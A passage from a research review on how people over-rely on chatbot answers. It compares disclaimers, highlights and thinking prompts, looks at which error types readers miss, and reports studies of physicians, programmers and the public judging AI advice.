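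On the logic questions, the disclaimer led people to follow more of the good advice and less of the bad, so it did more than make them cautious. But each participant answered only two logic questions, and the result did not carry over to the jars. None of the remedies reliably improved people's final accuracy on either task. After the advice, people got 46% of the logic questions right. They could have reached 62% by always choosing the correct answer when either they or the AI had it.

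Red highlights helped much less here than in the SUV experiment, probably for two reasons. A reader who sees a red cargo figure can tell exactly what to ask about next, but a red word in the middle of a logical argument may only mean that another word would have fitted. Participants in this experiment also couldn't ask GPT-4o anything, so noticing a doubtful word didn't help them settle the doubt.

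Participants generally gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer reduced this problem on the logic questions when people relied on the advice.

Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect. People who see the same sentence under every reply may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff do with alarms that ring too often. Their experiment could not detect this because half of the participants finished in under ten minutes and saw the disclaimer only four times.

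### General warnings and descriptions of where an AI fails

The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" has done worse in experiments. Kıyak and colleagues randomly assigned medical students who were using ChatGPT to work out diagnoses either to see this warning or not. According to Blanchard and colleagues, it did not change how much of ChatGPT's advice the students took. Similarly, in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, people became more sceptical of AI but no more resistant to particular false claims. Such warnings seem to do little harm to accuracy or goodwill, mainly because they have so little effect.

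Bo and colleagues' disclaimer may have worked better because it told people to do something (check the information and adapt it to the problem), or because participants had already given an answer of their own that they could defend. They may also have been less used to such messages than students who see ChatGPT's own notice every day. The two experiments don't show which of these explanations is right.

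A general warning applies equally to all 1,000 answers in the example above, so it gives even readers who believe it no reason to check the 90 wrong answers before the 910 right ones.

A more specific warning could help her choose. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately, following it when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. In the SUV experiment, such a description might have read "This tool often confuses cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down". A participant would then have known which number to look up and what mistake to look for, without becoming more doubtful of the tool's other answers.

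The evidence for this remedy is still thin, and the remedy depends on somebody knowing where the system fails. A general-purpose chatbot has more weak spots than a designer can list, and a new model may have different ones. Blanchard and colleagues note that even experts can struggle to identify the tasks on which AI does badly. They found no study that compared, in the same experiment, how people react to a subject where AI is error-prone and one where it is more reliable. So nobody knows whether a reader who learns that legal citations are often invented will keep checking them after the tenth correct one.

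Companies may also weaken their own warnings through advertising. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a firm that puts a disclaimer under its chatbot usually advertises the same chatbot as reliable. Customers may well believe the advertisement.

### Steps that make people think first

People can ignore the remedies described so far, but cognitive forcing interfaces make them do some thinking before they see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt quick judgments. An AI interface may impose a delay, ask for the user's own answer, or give advice without a direct recommendation.

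The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people made decisions about nutrition and some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), steps that forced people to think reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary AI explanations, but people tended to find the most effective steps frustrating and cumbersome. This is a serious problem for commercial products because users who dislike a step can switch to a chatbot without it.

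Bo and colleagues made all four groups answer before seeing any advice, because they thought that showing the question and the advice together makes over-reliance artificially high. The experiment can't show how much this step helped, since no group went without it.

Ashktorab and colleagues tested forcing steps with people who wrote longer texts using an AI assistant, some of whose suggestions contained hallucinated content. They recorded whether people copied, added to, edited or corrected the AI's text. These measures suit chatbot answers better than recording only whether people accept or reject them, because a user can keep most of a reply and still remove the error.

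Ghosh and colleagues also studied writing. They had 214 people each review five pieces of work that GPT-4o had planned and drafted, such as an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through a forcing step, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted people as over-relying if, in their feedback, they accepted work that contained an error.

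One kind of forcing step asked people to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed when choosing it. The other asked them to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants did one of these, some did both, and some only clicked a button marked "Proceed".

Over-reliance was lowest with the question about assumptions and highest with the what-if question, and the difference between the two was statistically significant. Neither differed significantly from clicking "Proceed". Under-reliance was also lowest with the question about assumptions, though those differences were not statistically significant. There is no sign that people who thought about assumptions rejected more good work, but the evidence that the question reduces over-reliance compared with no question is weak.

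A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for the task and for people's thinking styles, seems to contradict this. In it, people who answered the question about assumptions had less than half the odds of accurate feedback of people who only clicked "Proceed" (odds ratio 0.45). However, the adjusted results are the reverse of the unadjusted ones. Before the adjustment, accuracy was highest with the assumptions question, followed by both questions, no question and the what-if question. After it, the order was reversed. Accuracy was also lower on the tasks with planted errors before the adjustment and higher after it. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis predicted the odds of inaccurate feedback and the researchers misread them as the odds of accurate feedback. In that case, the question about assumptions would have roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback. The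 data would have to be reanalysed to settle this.

Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful for giving feedback, although answering both was not reliably better than answering neither. They found the question about assumptions alone less demanding than both together. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each version, 6 preferred the question about assumptions, 4 the what-if question and 1 no question. One interviewee complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", although a step that makes people think first is roughly meant to do that.

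Forcing steps also take time on every answer, including the correct ones. Suppose a step takes 20 seconds and lowers a user's over-reliance rate from 50% to 35%. Over 1,000 answers with 90 errors, it would take about five and a half hours and help users catch 13.5 more errors, or about 25 minutes for each. If the step appeared only on the 145 answers that the hypothetical flag marked, and worked equally well there, it would take 48 minutes and help users catch about 8 more errors, or 6 minutes for each. Users would also see the step on only about one answer in seven, which might make it easier to tolerate. But they would get the 36 unmarked errors without the step.

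## Which errors people miss most often

Flags and forcing steps help most with errors that readers would miss on their own, so designers need to know which errors those are. Whether a reader notices an error depends largely on what could reveal it. She may see that the answer contradicts itself or something she already knows. Otherwise, she has to check it against an outside source.

### What gives an error away

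Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the ferry to an island. The table lists eight types of error, with an invented example of each.

| Type of error | What the chatbot writes | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning step | The ferry leaves at 10:40 and takes 75 minutes, so it arrives at 11:35 | The text itself, because the sum gives 11:55 |
| Wrong number or date | The crossing takes 45 minutes | The timetable, or having made the crossing |
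| Right fact about the wrong entity | A correct fare, but for the ferry from the next port | The fare list for the right port |
| Omission of a needed condition | You can take a car (but drivers have to book, which the chatbot leaves out) | The operator's rules, or experience with similar ferries |
| Outdated fact | Last summer's departure times | A source with a later date |
| Invented citation | A reference to a passenger guide that nobody wrote | A search for the guide |
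| Real citation that does not support the claim | Bicycles travel free, with a link to a page that never mentions bicycles | The linked page |
| Answer invented where no data exist | The ferry runs late on 12% of days, although nobody records delays | Learning that no such records exist |

Readers can catch only the faulty sum by checking the answer against itself. Whether they notice the wrong crossing time or the old timetable depends on what they already know. Someone who takes the ferry every week would catch both without looking anything up, while a tourist would need the operator's website.

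Readers can check more of an answer when it shows more of its working. In the SUV task, GPT-3.5's seats-up mistake would have been visible in the reply if it had listed both cargo figures with labels.

Omissions and invented data are hard to catch for other reasons. The answer that leaves out the booking rule, like the earlier one that left out a drug interaction, contains no false sentence, so an interface that colours doubtful words can't reveal the omission. A reader who searches for the invented 12% and finds no figure can't tell whether the records don't exist or she searched badly.

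### Ten scientists and a list of errors

The most detailed comparison of error types comes from *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model, answered the questions using passages that a search program picked from the papers.

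In a two-hour session, the experts first read the answers and said aloud what was wrong with them. They then assessed the answers using 34 questions about particular kinds of error, which the researchers had built from the faults they found in 68 earlier answers. The table shows how many of the ten experts reported some of these errors. The last column seems to count only experts who had not reported the error before, since no row adds up to more than ten.

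| Error | Reported without the list | Reported with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the paper said | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline, wrong in the details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out details | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Credited one paper with another's content | 3 | 2 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
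| Invented numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The experts did worst on citations. Only one of them set out to check the references, and another noticed a mistake because it was in the expert's own name. Once they had the list, eight experts reported invented details, such as false authors, journals or dates, though the text of the paper names only five of them. An invented citation is one of the easiest errors to confirm, because a short search is usually enough. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that most of the experts didn't know that models invent citations, and that they lacked the time to check references. Lawyers have made the same mistake, and Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned them for filing invented citations.

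All ten experts noticed without help when the model had misunderstood a paper, as expected, since they were reading about their own work. Most users ask a chatbot about a paper because they haven't read it, so they are probably less likely to notice such errors.

The same caution applies to omissions, which all ten experts noticed in some form. In one of the earlier answers, the system described how a team had tested its microphones before using them. It correctly named four measurements but left out the calibration settings, without which the results are hard to interpret. The specialists who knew the work saw the gap at once, but anyone else would have taken the four correct measurements for a full answer. One expert worried that users who had not read a paper closely would never know that the system had ignored an important part of it.

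Another expert asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which are components that steer light by diffraction, and got an answer about their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the expert said. "But it's not the question that was asked." A reader can notice this kind of error by rereading her own question, without checking an outside source, but only one expert reported such an error without the list.

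These numbers are not detection rates, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not plant the errors and nobody knows how many of each kind the answers contained. Only one expert reported invented numbers, and the list prompted no further reports. The model may rarely have invented numbers, or the list may not have helped the experts find them. The result for citations is clearer because the list prompted experts to report errors they had missed at first. Ordinary readers would probably do worse on most rows of the table, since the experts were looking for faults in answers about papers they had written.

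### Errors that are almost right

People can also miss an error because it is small. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this by varying the size of the error in answers to the same question. For each of 54 general-knowledge questions, they had GPT-3.5 write a true answer, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. In one set, the true answer gave a colour as white. The minor fabrication changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the major one changed it to "a brilliant shade of neon green" that space agencies were supposedly keeping secret.

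The researchers asked 419 Americans to rate 18 answers each, of which six were true, six had minor errors and six had major errors. The scale ran from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), and the researchers counted an error as detected if the person gave the answer a 1 or a 2. People detected 53% of the major errors and 29% of the minor ones. They rated 72% of the true answers as accurate.

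The scoring probably understates how often people noticed errors. Participants who chose 3, "unsure", were counted as having missed the error, although an unsure user may go on to check the answer. Answers with minor errors received an average rating of 3.2, close to "unsure". A rating of 4 meant "somewhat accurate", which is reasonable for a paragraph with one altered detail, so a participant who had spotted the violet hue could have chosen it. The major errors also came with more sensational language, and some people may have reacted to the talk of secrets rather than to the false colour.

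With every answer, about half of the participants saw a warning that responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The warning was modelled on ChatGPT's own.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors detected | 25% | 32% |
| Major errors detected | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning helped people detect both kinds of error without making them doubt the true answers, though they still missed about two-thirds of the minor errors. A similar warning worked less well among Kıyak's medical students. However, two-thirds of the answers in this experiment contained planted errors, and the participants' only job was to judge answers, so they had good reason to take the warning seriously.

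Nahar and colleagues also gave people "like", "dislike" and "share" buttons. People liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of those with minor errors and 34% of those with major ones. The warning did not reliably change what they liked or shared. Companies use this kind of feedback to improve their models. If users like half of the answers with minor errors, their feedback will do little to discourage those errors.

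People can overlook an error that is close to the truth. In a well-known example from psychology, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use this Moses illusion to describe a kind of mistake that language models make, but it also offers an explanation of what human readers miss. Moses fits the sentence because he is another biblical figure with a famous story about water. If the question had named Napoleon, presumably hardly anyone would have answered "two".

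The illusion shows that readers can miss an error even when they know the correct fact, because a wrong detail that fits its context doesn't prompt them to use what they know. Language models choose words that fit their context, so their errors are often of this kind. One system that Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested expanded the "BVI" in "BVI noise", a term from research on aircraft sound, as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction". The wrong phrase is a real technical term with almost the right initials, and the system wrote a consistent explanation around it.

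The Moses illusion should explain missed errors in side details better than missed errors in the main point of an answer. The false name in the illusion is in the background of a question about numbers, but the false detail in an AI answer may be what the reader asked for, and she will presumably look at it more closely. For example, someone who asks when a museum opened may check the year against her memory but miss the wrong founder's name in the next sentence.

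Nahar and colleagues deliberately did not ask participants whether they knew the answers, so their results fit this explanation but don't test it. Researchers could test it directly by first finding out what people know, then changing one name in an otherwise identical answer to either a close match or an absurd one. If people who know the truth miss the close match far more often than the absurd one, they miss it because it fits the context. If they catch both equally often, ignorance better explains most missed errors.

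### Errors that take work to check

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied errors in programming, where readers can often check an answer by running it. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The researchers compared its answers with the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources, and found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one error.

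They then showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, ChatGPT's answer and the human answer to the same question, without saying which was which. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. The programmers had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions each. They could run code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. The programmers did not notice that 39% of the wrong answers were wrong, even though each came with a human answer to compare it with.

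Kabir and colleagues did not count the missed errors by type, but they report that people often missed an error, or underestimated how serious it was, when checking meant running the code or reading long documentation. For example, a function that ChatGPT has made up looks like any other until somebody tries to use it. Other mistakes are visible to anyone who reads the code carefully. ChatGPT sometimes wrote loops with impossible conditions, such as one that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10.

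Seven of the 12 programmers said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Of all eight ChatGPT answers, five (63%) were wrong. With so few people and questions, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be due to chance. The programmers seem to have chosen among ChatGPT's answers with little regard to whether they were right.

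The 39% may also be lower than the rate in other subjects. Running code is a quick test that doesn't rely on trusting a source, and every participant tested at least some code. Readers of medical or historical answers have no equivalent test.

Evidence on wrong numbers and dates is scattered. Everyone who received the wrong SUV figure believed it, and 71% of Xu, Feng and Chen's ChatGPT group accepted the false date for the Copenhagen summit. People needed an outside source to spot either error. The NASA experts did better, since eight of them noticed answers that were right in outline but wrong in details such as values or terms. None of these studies compared a wrong number with, for example, a wrong name in otherwise identical answers, so they can't show that numbers are especially hard to check.

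### Answers where no data exist

Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *You Always Get an Answer*, studied an error that users had almost no way to detect. They worked with AI personas, invented characters that speak for groups of real people and that designers and marketers use to learn about customers. The researchers' software grouped survey respondents who gave similar answers, and a language model then replied to questions in the voice of each group, using the survey data.

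The 54 participants asked the personas a series of questions, including one whose answer was not in the survey. The persona made up a plausible answer to that question 52% of the time. When it did, users accepted the incorrect answer 57% of the time and otherwise correctly reported that there was no answer. They were significantly more likely to get the question wrong when the persona had invented an answer than when it had not.

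Participants did not know the survey well enough to realise that it lacked the answer, so they had to take the persona's word for it. They did find the replies to this question long and unclear, which might have been a hint. It would have been much better if the persona had replied that the survey lacked the answer. The experts in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study valued such admissions, and one praised the system's "very virtuous response" when, instead of guessing, it replied that it could not read a paper's figures.

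A user with no data to check an answer against can still ask the question again in different words. Kim, Gal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of confident error. They call an error a semantic illusion, after the Moses example, if at least one rewording or change of instructions or settings produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. ChatGPT's false date for the Copenhagen summit was a semantic illusion, because ChatGPT gave the right dates when asked directly.

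Asking again is a weaker check than this suggests. Even among semantic illusions, rewording a typical question 30 times produced a right answer only about 17% of the time with Google's Gemma and 13% with Meta's Llama. For a confabulation, no amount of asking would produce the right answer. Someone who asks once more will therefore usually get another wrong answer. A different one at least gives her a contradiction to follow up, but she may take a repeated one as confirmation.

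### The errors that models make most often

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) measured how often models make errors, not how often people miss them. Annotators checked 800 replies from real conversations between April and August 2023 and found a hallucination in 251 of them (31.4%). The rate was 60% for replies to questions about maths and numbers. The annotators sorted the hallucinations by what the reply conflicted with.

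| The reply conflicted with | Replies | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Established facts | 157 | 62.5% |
| The user's own request | 85 | 33.9% |
| Itself or the earlier conversation | 9 | 3.6% |

On these figures, users could have noticed roughly 37% of the hallucinations by rereading the conversation, and would have needed knowledge or an outside source for the rest. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some replies that the annotators classed as factual errors also contradicted themselves. One gave the same formula for the energy of a falling object and a lifted one, then concluded that the energies differed. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and the models are now three years old, so the proportions are at best a rough guide to current chatbots.

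Kabir and colleagues also counted errors by type. Of ChatGPT's faulty programming answers, 54% contained conceptual errors, in which it misunderstood the question, 36% factual errors, 28% errors in code and 12% errors in terminology. Some answers contained more than one type. In one example of a conceptual error, ChatGPT was asked how to use public and private access modifiers, which control what other parts of a program may use, and instead explained the benefits of a related idea. A programmer who wanted instructions would probably notice that she hadn't received any. Conceptual errors, the most common type, may therefore be among the easier ones to catch.

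A rare error can do as much damage as a common one if people seldom notice it. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 answers misread the question, and readers miss 20% of these errors. Another 15 contain an invented citation, and readers miss 90% of those. Readers would then miss 12 misreadings and 13 or 14 invented citations, even though misreadings are four times as common.

People can complain only about errors they notice, so complaints depend on both how common an error is and how often people notice it. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) sorts 87 student comments about hallucinations. Nearly a quarter concerned wrong or non-existent sources, and 14% concerned answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. One student described an assistant that gave a wrong answer and "kept digging deeper".

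The students complained often about sources, while the NASA experts failed to notice invented citations. The two groups used citations differently. A student who needs a reference for an essay will try to find it and quickly learn if it doesn't exist. An expert judging an answer about her own paper has little reason to look up the references at the end. Omissions are less likely to be discovered by looking something up, so 14% probably understates how common they are.

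### Why any ranking is tentative

Blanchard and colleagues point out that no study in their review compared different kinds of content within one experiment. Studies of medical answers typically use only medical answers, so if participants are careful, nobody can tell whether the medical subject is the reason.

Comparing rates across experiments doesn't solve this problem. Nahar and colleagues' participants detected 29% of minor errors, and Kabir and colleagues' programmers recognised 61% of wrong answers. But the first group spent about 13 minutes on 18 answers, or roughly 43 seconds each, while the programmers had about four minutes for each pair of answers and could run the code. The gap may be due to time and tools rather than the type of error.

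The size of an error is the exception, since Nahar and colleagues varied it within one experiment. It is therefore fairly safe to say that people miss small errors more often than glaring ones, apart from the doubt about sensational wording. The finding that people overlook invented citations until someone tells them to look comes from ten experts and one model. There is no measured rate for outdated facts.

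To compare error types fairly, researchers would start with true answers and plant one randomly chosen type of error in each, so that every participant saw several types on the same subjects. Participants would mark the passage they thought was wrong, and the researchers would record which sources each participant opened. Omissions would need a separate question, such as what else a person should know before acting on the answer, because there is no passage to mark.

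## Whether knowledge of the subject helps

The NASA experts noticed when a model had misread their papers, but almost none of them checked its references, and programmers overlooked many of ChatGPT's mistakes in their own field. Expertise protects people unevenly, partly because the word covers three different things: knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how AI systems fail, and confidence in one's own knowledge. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a drug may know the dose, may know that chatbots sometimes invent references, and may feel sure of the dose whether or not she is right. A software engineer may understand chatbots well but know nothing about drugs, and a pharmacist who trained thirty years ago may be sure of a limit that has since changed.

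Knowledge of the subject can help the pharmacist in two ways. If the chatbot gives a limit of 8 grams and she remembers 4, she doubts the answer even if she had no plan to check it. She can also check quickly, because she knows which reference book to open and which line to read. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and she can check in 1 minute and catch 9 errors in 10. By the earlier formula, k ÷ (p × s), checking saves her time on average when an error would waste more than about 11 minutes. For a patient who needs 10 minutes to check and catches half of the errors, the threshold is 200 minutes.

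The AI's answer can conflict with hers only if she already has one in mind. To check it easily, she only needs to know where to look, so checking can still help when she has forgotten the dose.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical knowledge protects doctors from planted errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the replies. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Three doctors scored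 the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis named first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These figures average all six cases, so they understate the harm in the three where the advice was wrong. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the unadjusted gap in first-choice diagnoses, 14.4 points overall, was about 29 points in the other three. Physicians offered the faulty advice would then have named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. If the errors had no effect on the others, the gap in the faulty cases was about 41 points among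 those who consulted it.

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), required the errors to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors, so the physicians should have had the knowledge to catch them. But everyone in the trial received AI advice, so part of the gap between the two groups may reflect how much sound advice helped one group rather than how much the errors harmed the other.

Errors from other kinds of medical AI have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

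Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians diagnose up to six patients in an hour using their usual resources, with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have rejected its advice, or asked questions too narrow to get its best answers. *AI Consilium* describes two later trials in which AI did improve physicians' scores, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

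### Specialists who answer before they see the advice

To tell whether a doctor's knowledge conflicted with AI advice, researchers have to record what the doctor believed before seeing it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of 46 physicians from 21 countries who assess skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw the reply of CORA, an AI system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. The physician rated whether each passage supported the reply and could then change the answer. The researchers did not plant errors, so all the wrong replies were CORA's own.

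The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table breaks down their 736 decisions, using the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians had started with the right answer in only 48 of these, so their knowledge gave them a correct reason to doubt CORA about half of the time. They kept the right answer in 31 of the 48. Their accuracy across these 92 decisions fell from 52% before they saw CORA's answer to 34% afterward.

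CORA was also wrong more often on questions that the physicians found hard. Working alone, the physicians were right in 73% of decisions where CORA was right and 52% where it was wrong. Experts' knowledge will protect them less if AI systems tend to fail on the same questions as they do. Researchers who plant errors can miss this problem, because they may plant them in questions that experts find easy.

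Physicians often gave up a right answer when they judged that at least one of CORA's cited passages supported its wrong one. They kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's answer. A passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians gave up what they knew because of this resemblance.

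These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician already inclined to give in to CORA may have judged the passages more generously. The study also had no group that simply answered each question twice, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians not to look anything up elsewhere, so the study provides little evidence about easy checks. The physicians might have caught more of CORA's errors with a guideline available.

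### Members of the public with capable models

People without medical training face a different problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one scenario, the symptoms came from bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

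The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a site they trusted, such as the website of Britain's National Health Service. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

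| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their ordinary resources | Roughly 47% | No reliable difference from people using the models |

(The 47% is a calculation. Bean and colleagues report that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, and the estimate assumes that 34% of the people with a model did so.)

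The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their chats with participants, compared with about 95% of cases when they were given the full scenario. Participants then named one in at most 34.5% of cases, so more correct answers were lost after the models gave them than because the models failed to give them.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those users mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, but patients may not know which symptoms matter. Several users also asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply.

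Other failures came from the replies. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In another, it recommended calling a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line, although the study took place in the UK. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

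Users struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two users seemed to judge the model as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it, which is a way to check an answer without medical knowledge.

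Users often received a correct suggestion but passed it over, so many of these failures were not over-reliance. Medical knowledge could have helped them decide which symptoms to mention and recognise which condition fitted. But Bean and colleagues did not compare doctors with the public, so their results are only indirect evidence of how much that knowledge helps.

The scoring also explains part of the gap between 95% and 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition, so a model that lists several has more chances to be right than a person who names one or two. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people in both groups answered in the same form.

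The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own symptoms better than ones they have read about. Ethan Goh, who led the 2024 trial with physicians, told CNA something similar in *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that ChatGPT's current models are much better at health questions than the one in the study. A newer model might ask for missing symptoms, but higher benchmark scores may not show whether it does. When a model played the patient in the study, it identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and its results across scenarios did not predict theirs.

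### Learning how AI fails

Doctors' medical knowledge may not be enough for them to notice AI errors, and the evidence that teaching them about AI helps is weak. One early experiment suggests that the wrong kind of training can do harm. In this 2023 field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group GPT-4 for tasks that suited it and for one that the researchers expected it to handle badly. In the difficult task, consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose correctly, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short training in how to use it.

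The training may have made the consultants more willing to use the model without teaching them when not to. The researchers chose the task because GPT-4 was bad at it, so the result can't be used to predict where current models fail. It does show that getting answers from a model and judging those answers are different skills.

Qazi and colleagues' course was much longer and included the critical evaluation of AI output, yet errors still lowered the physicians' scores. All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 doctors, also included only doctors with AI training. Based on a comparison with earlier work, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests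 that AI support may help doctors more if they have had such training. To test the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random and give both groups right and wrong advice.

After one lecture on AI, medical students apparently still could not tell whether a chatbot had improved or worsened their diagnoses. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) taught 185 second-year students about the abilities and limits of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a patient before and after using a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students became more accurate, those of 26 became less accurate, and those of the other 94 stayed equally accurate. The weakest students improved most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did, so they could tell that it had changed their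 minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. The exercise had no control group, and some students might have improved simply by thinking about the patient again.

More specific information about an answer seems to help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients using advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the patients contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and score for each piece of advice. The score was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than the others (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it was about 15 points on each of them.

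The physicians saw both aids together, so the trial can't show whether the general figure or the rating of each case made the difference. This kind of traffic light is also better at catching planted errors than ChatGPT's own mistakes. The other models are unlikely to repeat an error that the researchers inserted into ChatGPT's advice, but they may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light would then be green.

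Outside medicine, Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers measured this knowledge rather than teaching it, so people who had more of it may also have differed in other ways. Some participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, so a mistaken idea of where AI fails can lead to under-reliance, or at least to a lot of unnecessary checking.

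### Confidence in one's own knowledge

Physicians working with CORA often had to choose between their own first answer and CORA's. In 219 decisions, exactly one of the two was right, and in 171 of these (78%) it was CORA's. If the physicians had always adopted CORA's answer, they would have been right 87.5% of the time overall, compared with the 82.6% they achieved using their own judgment.

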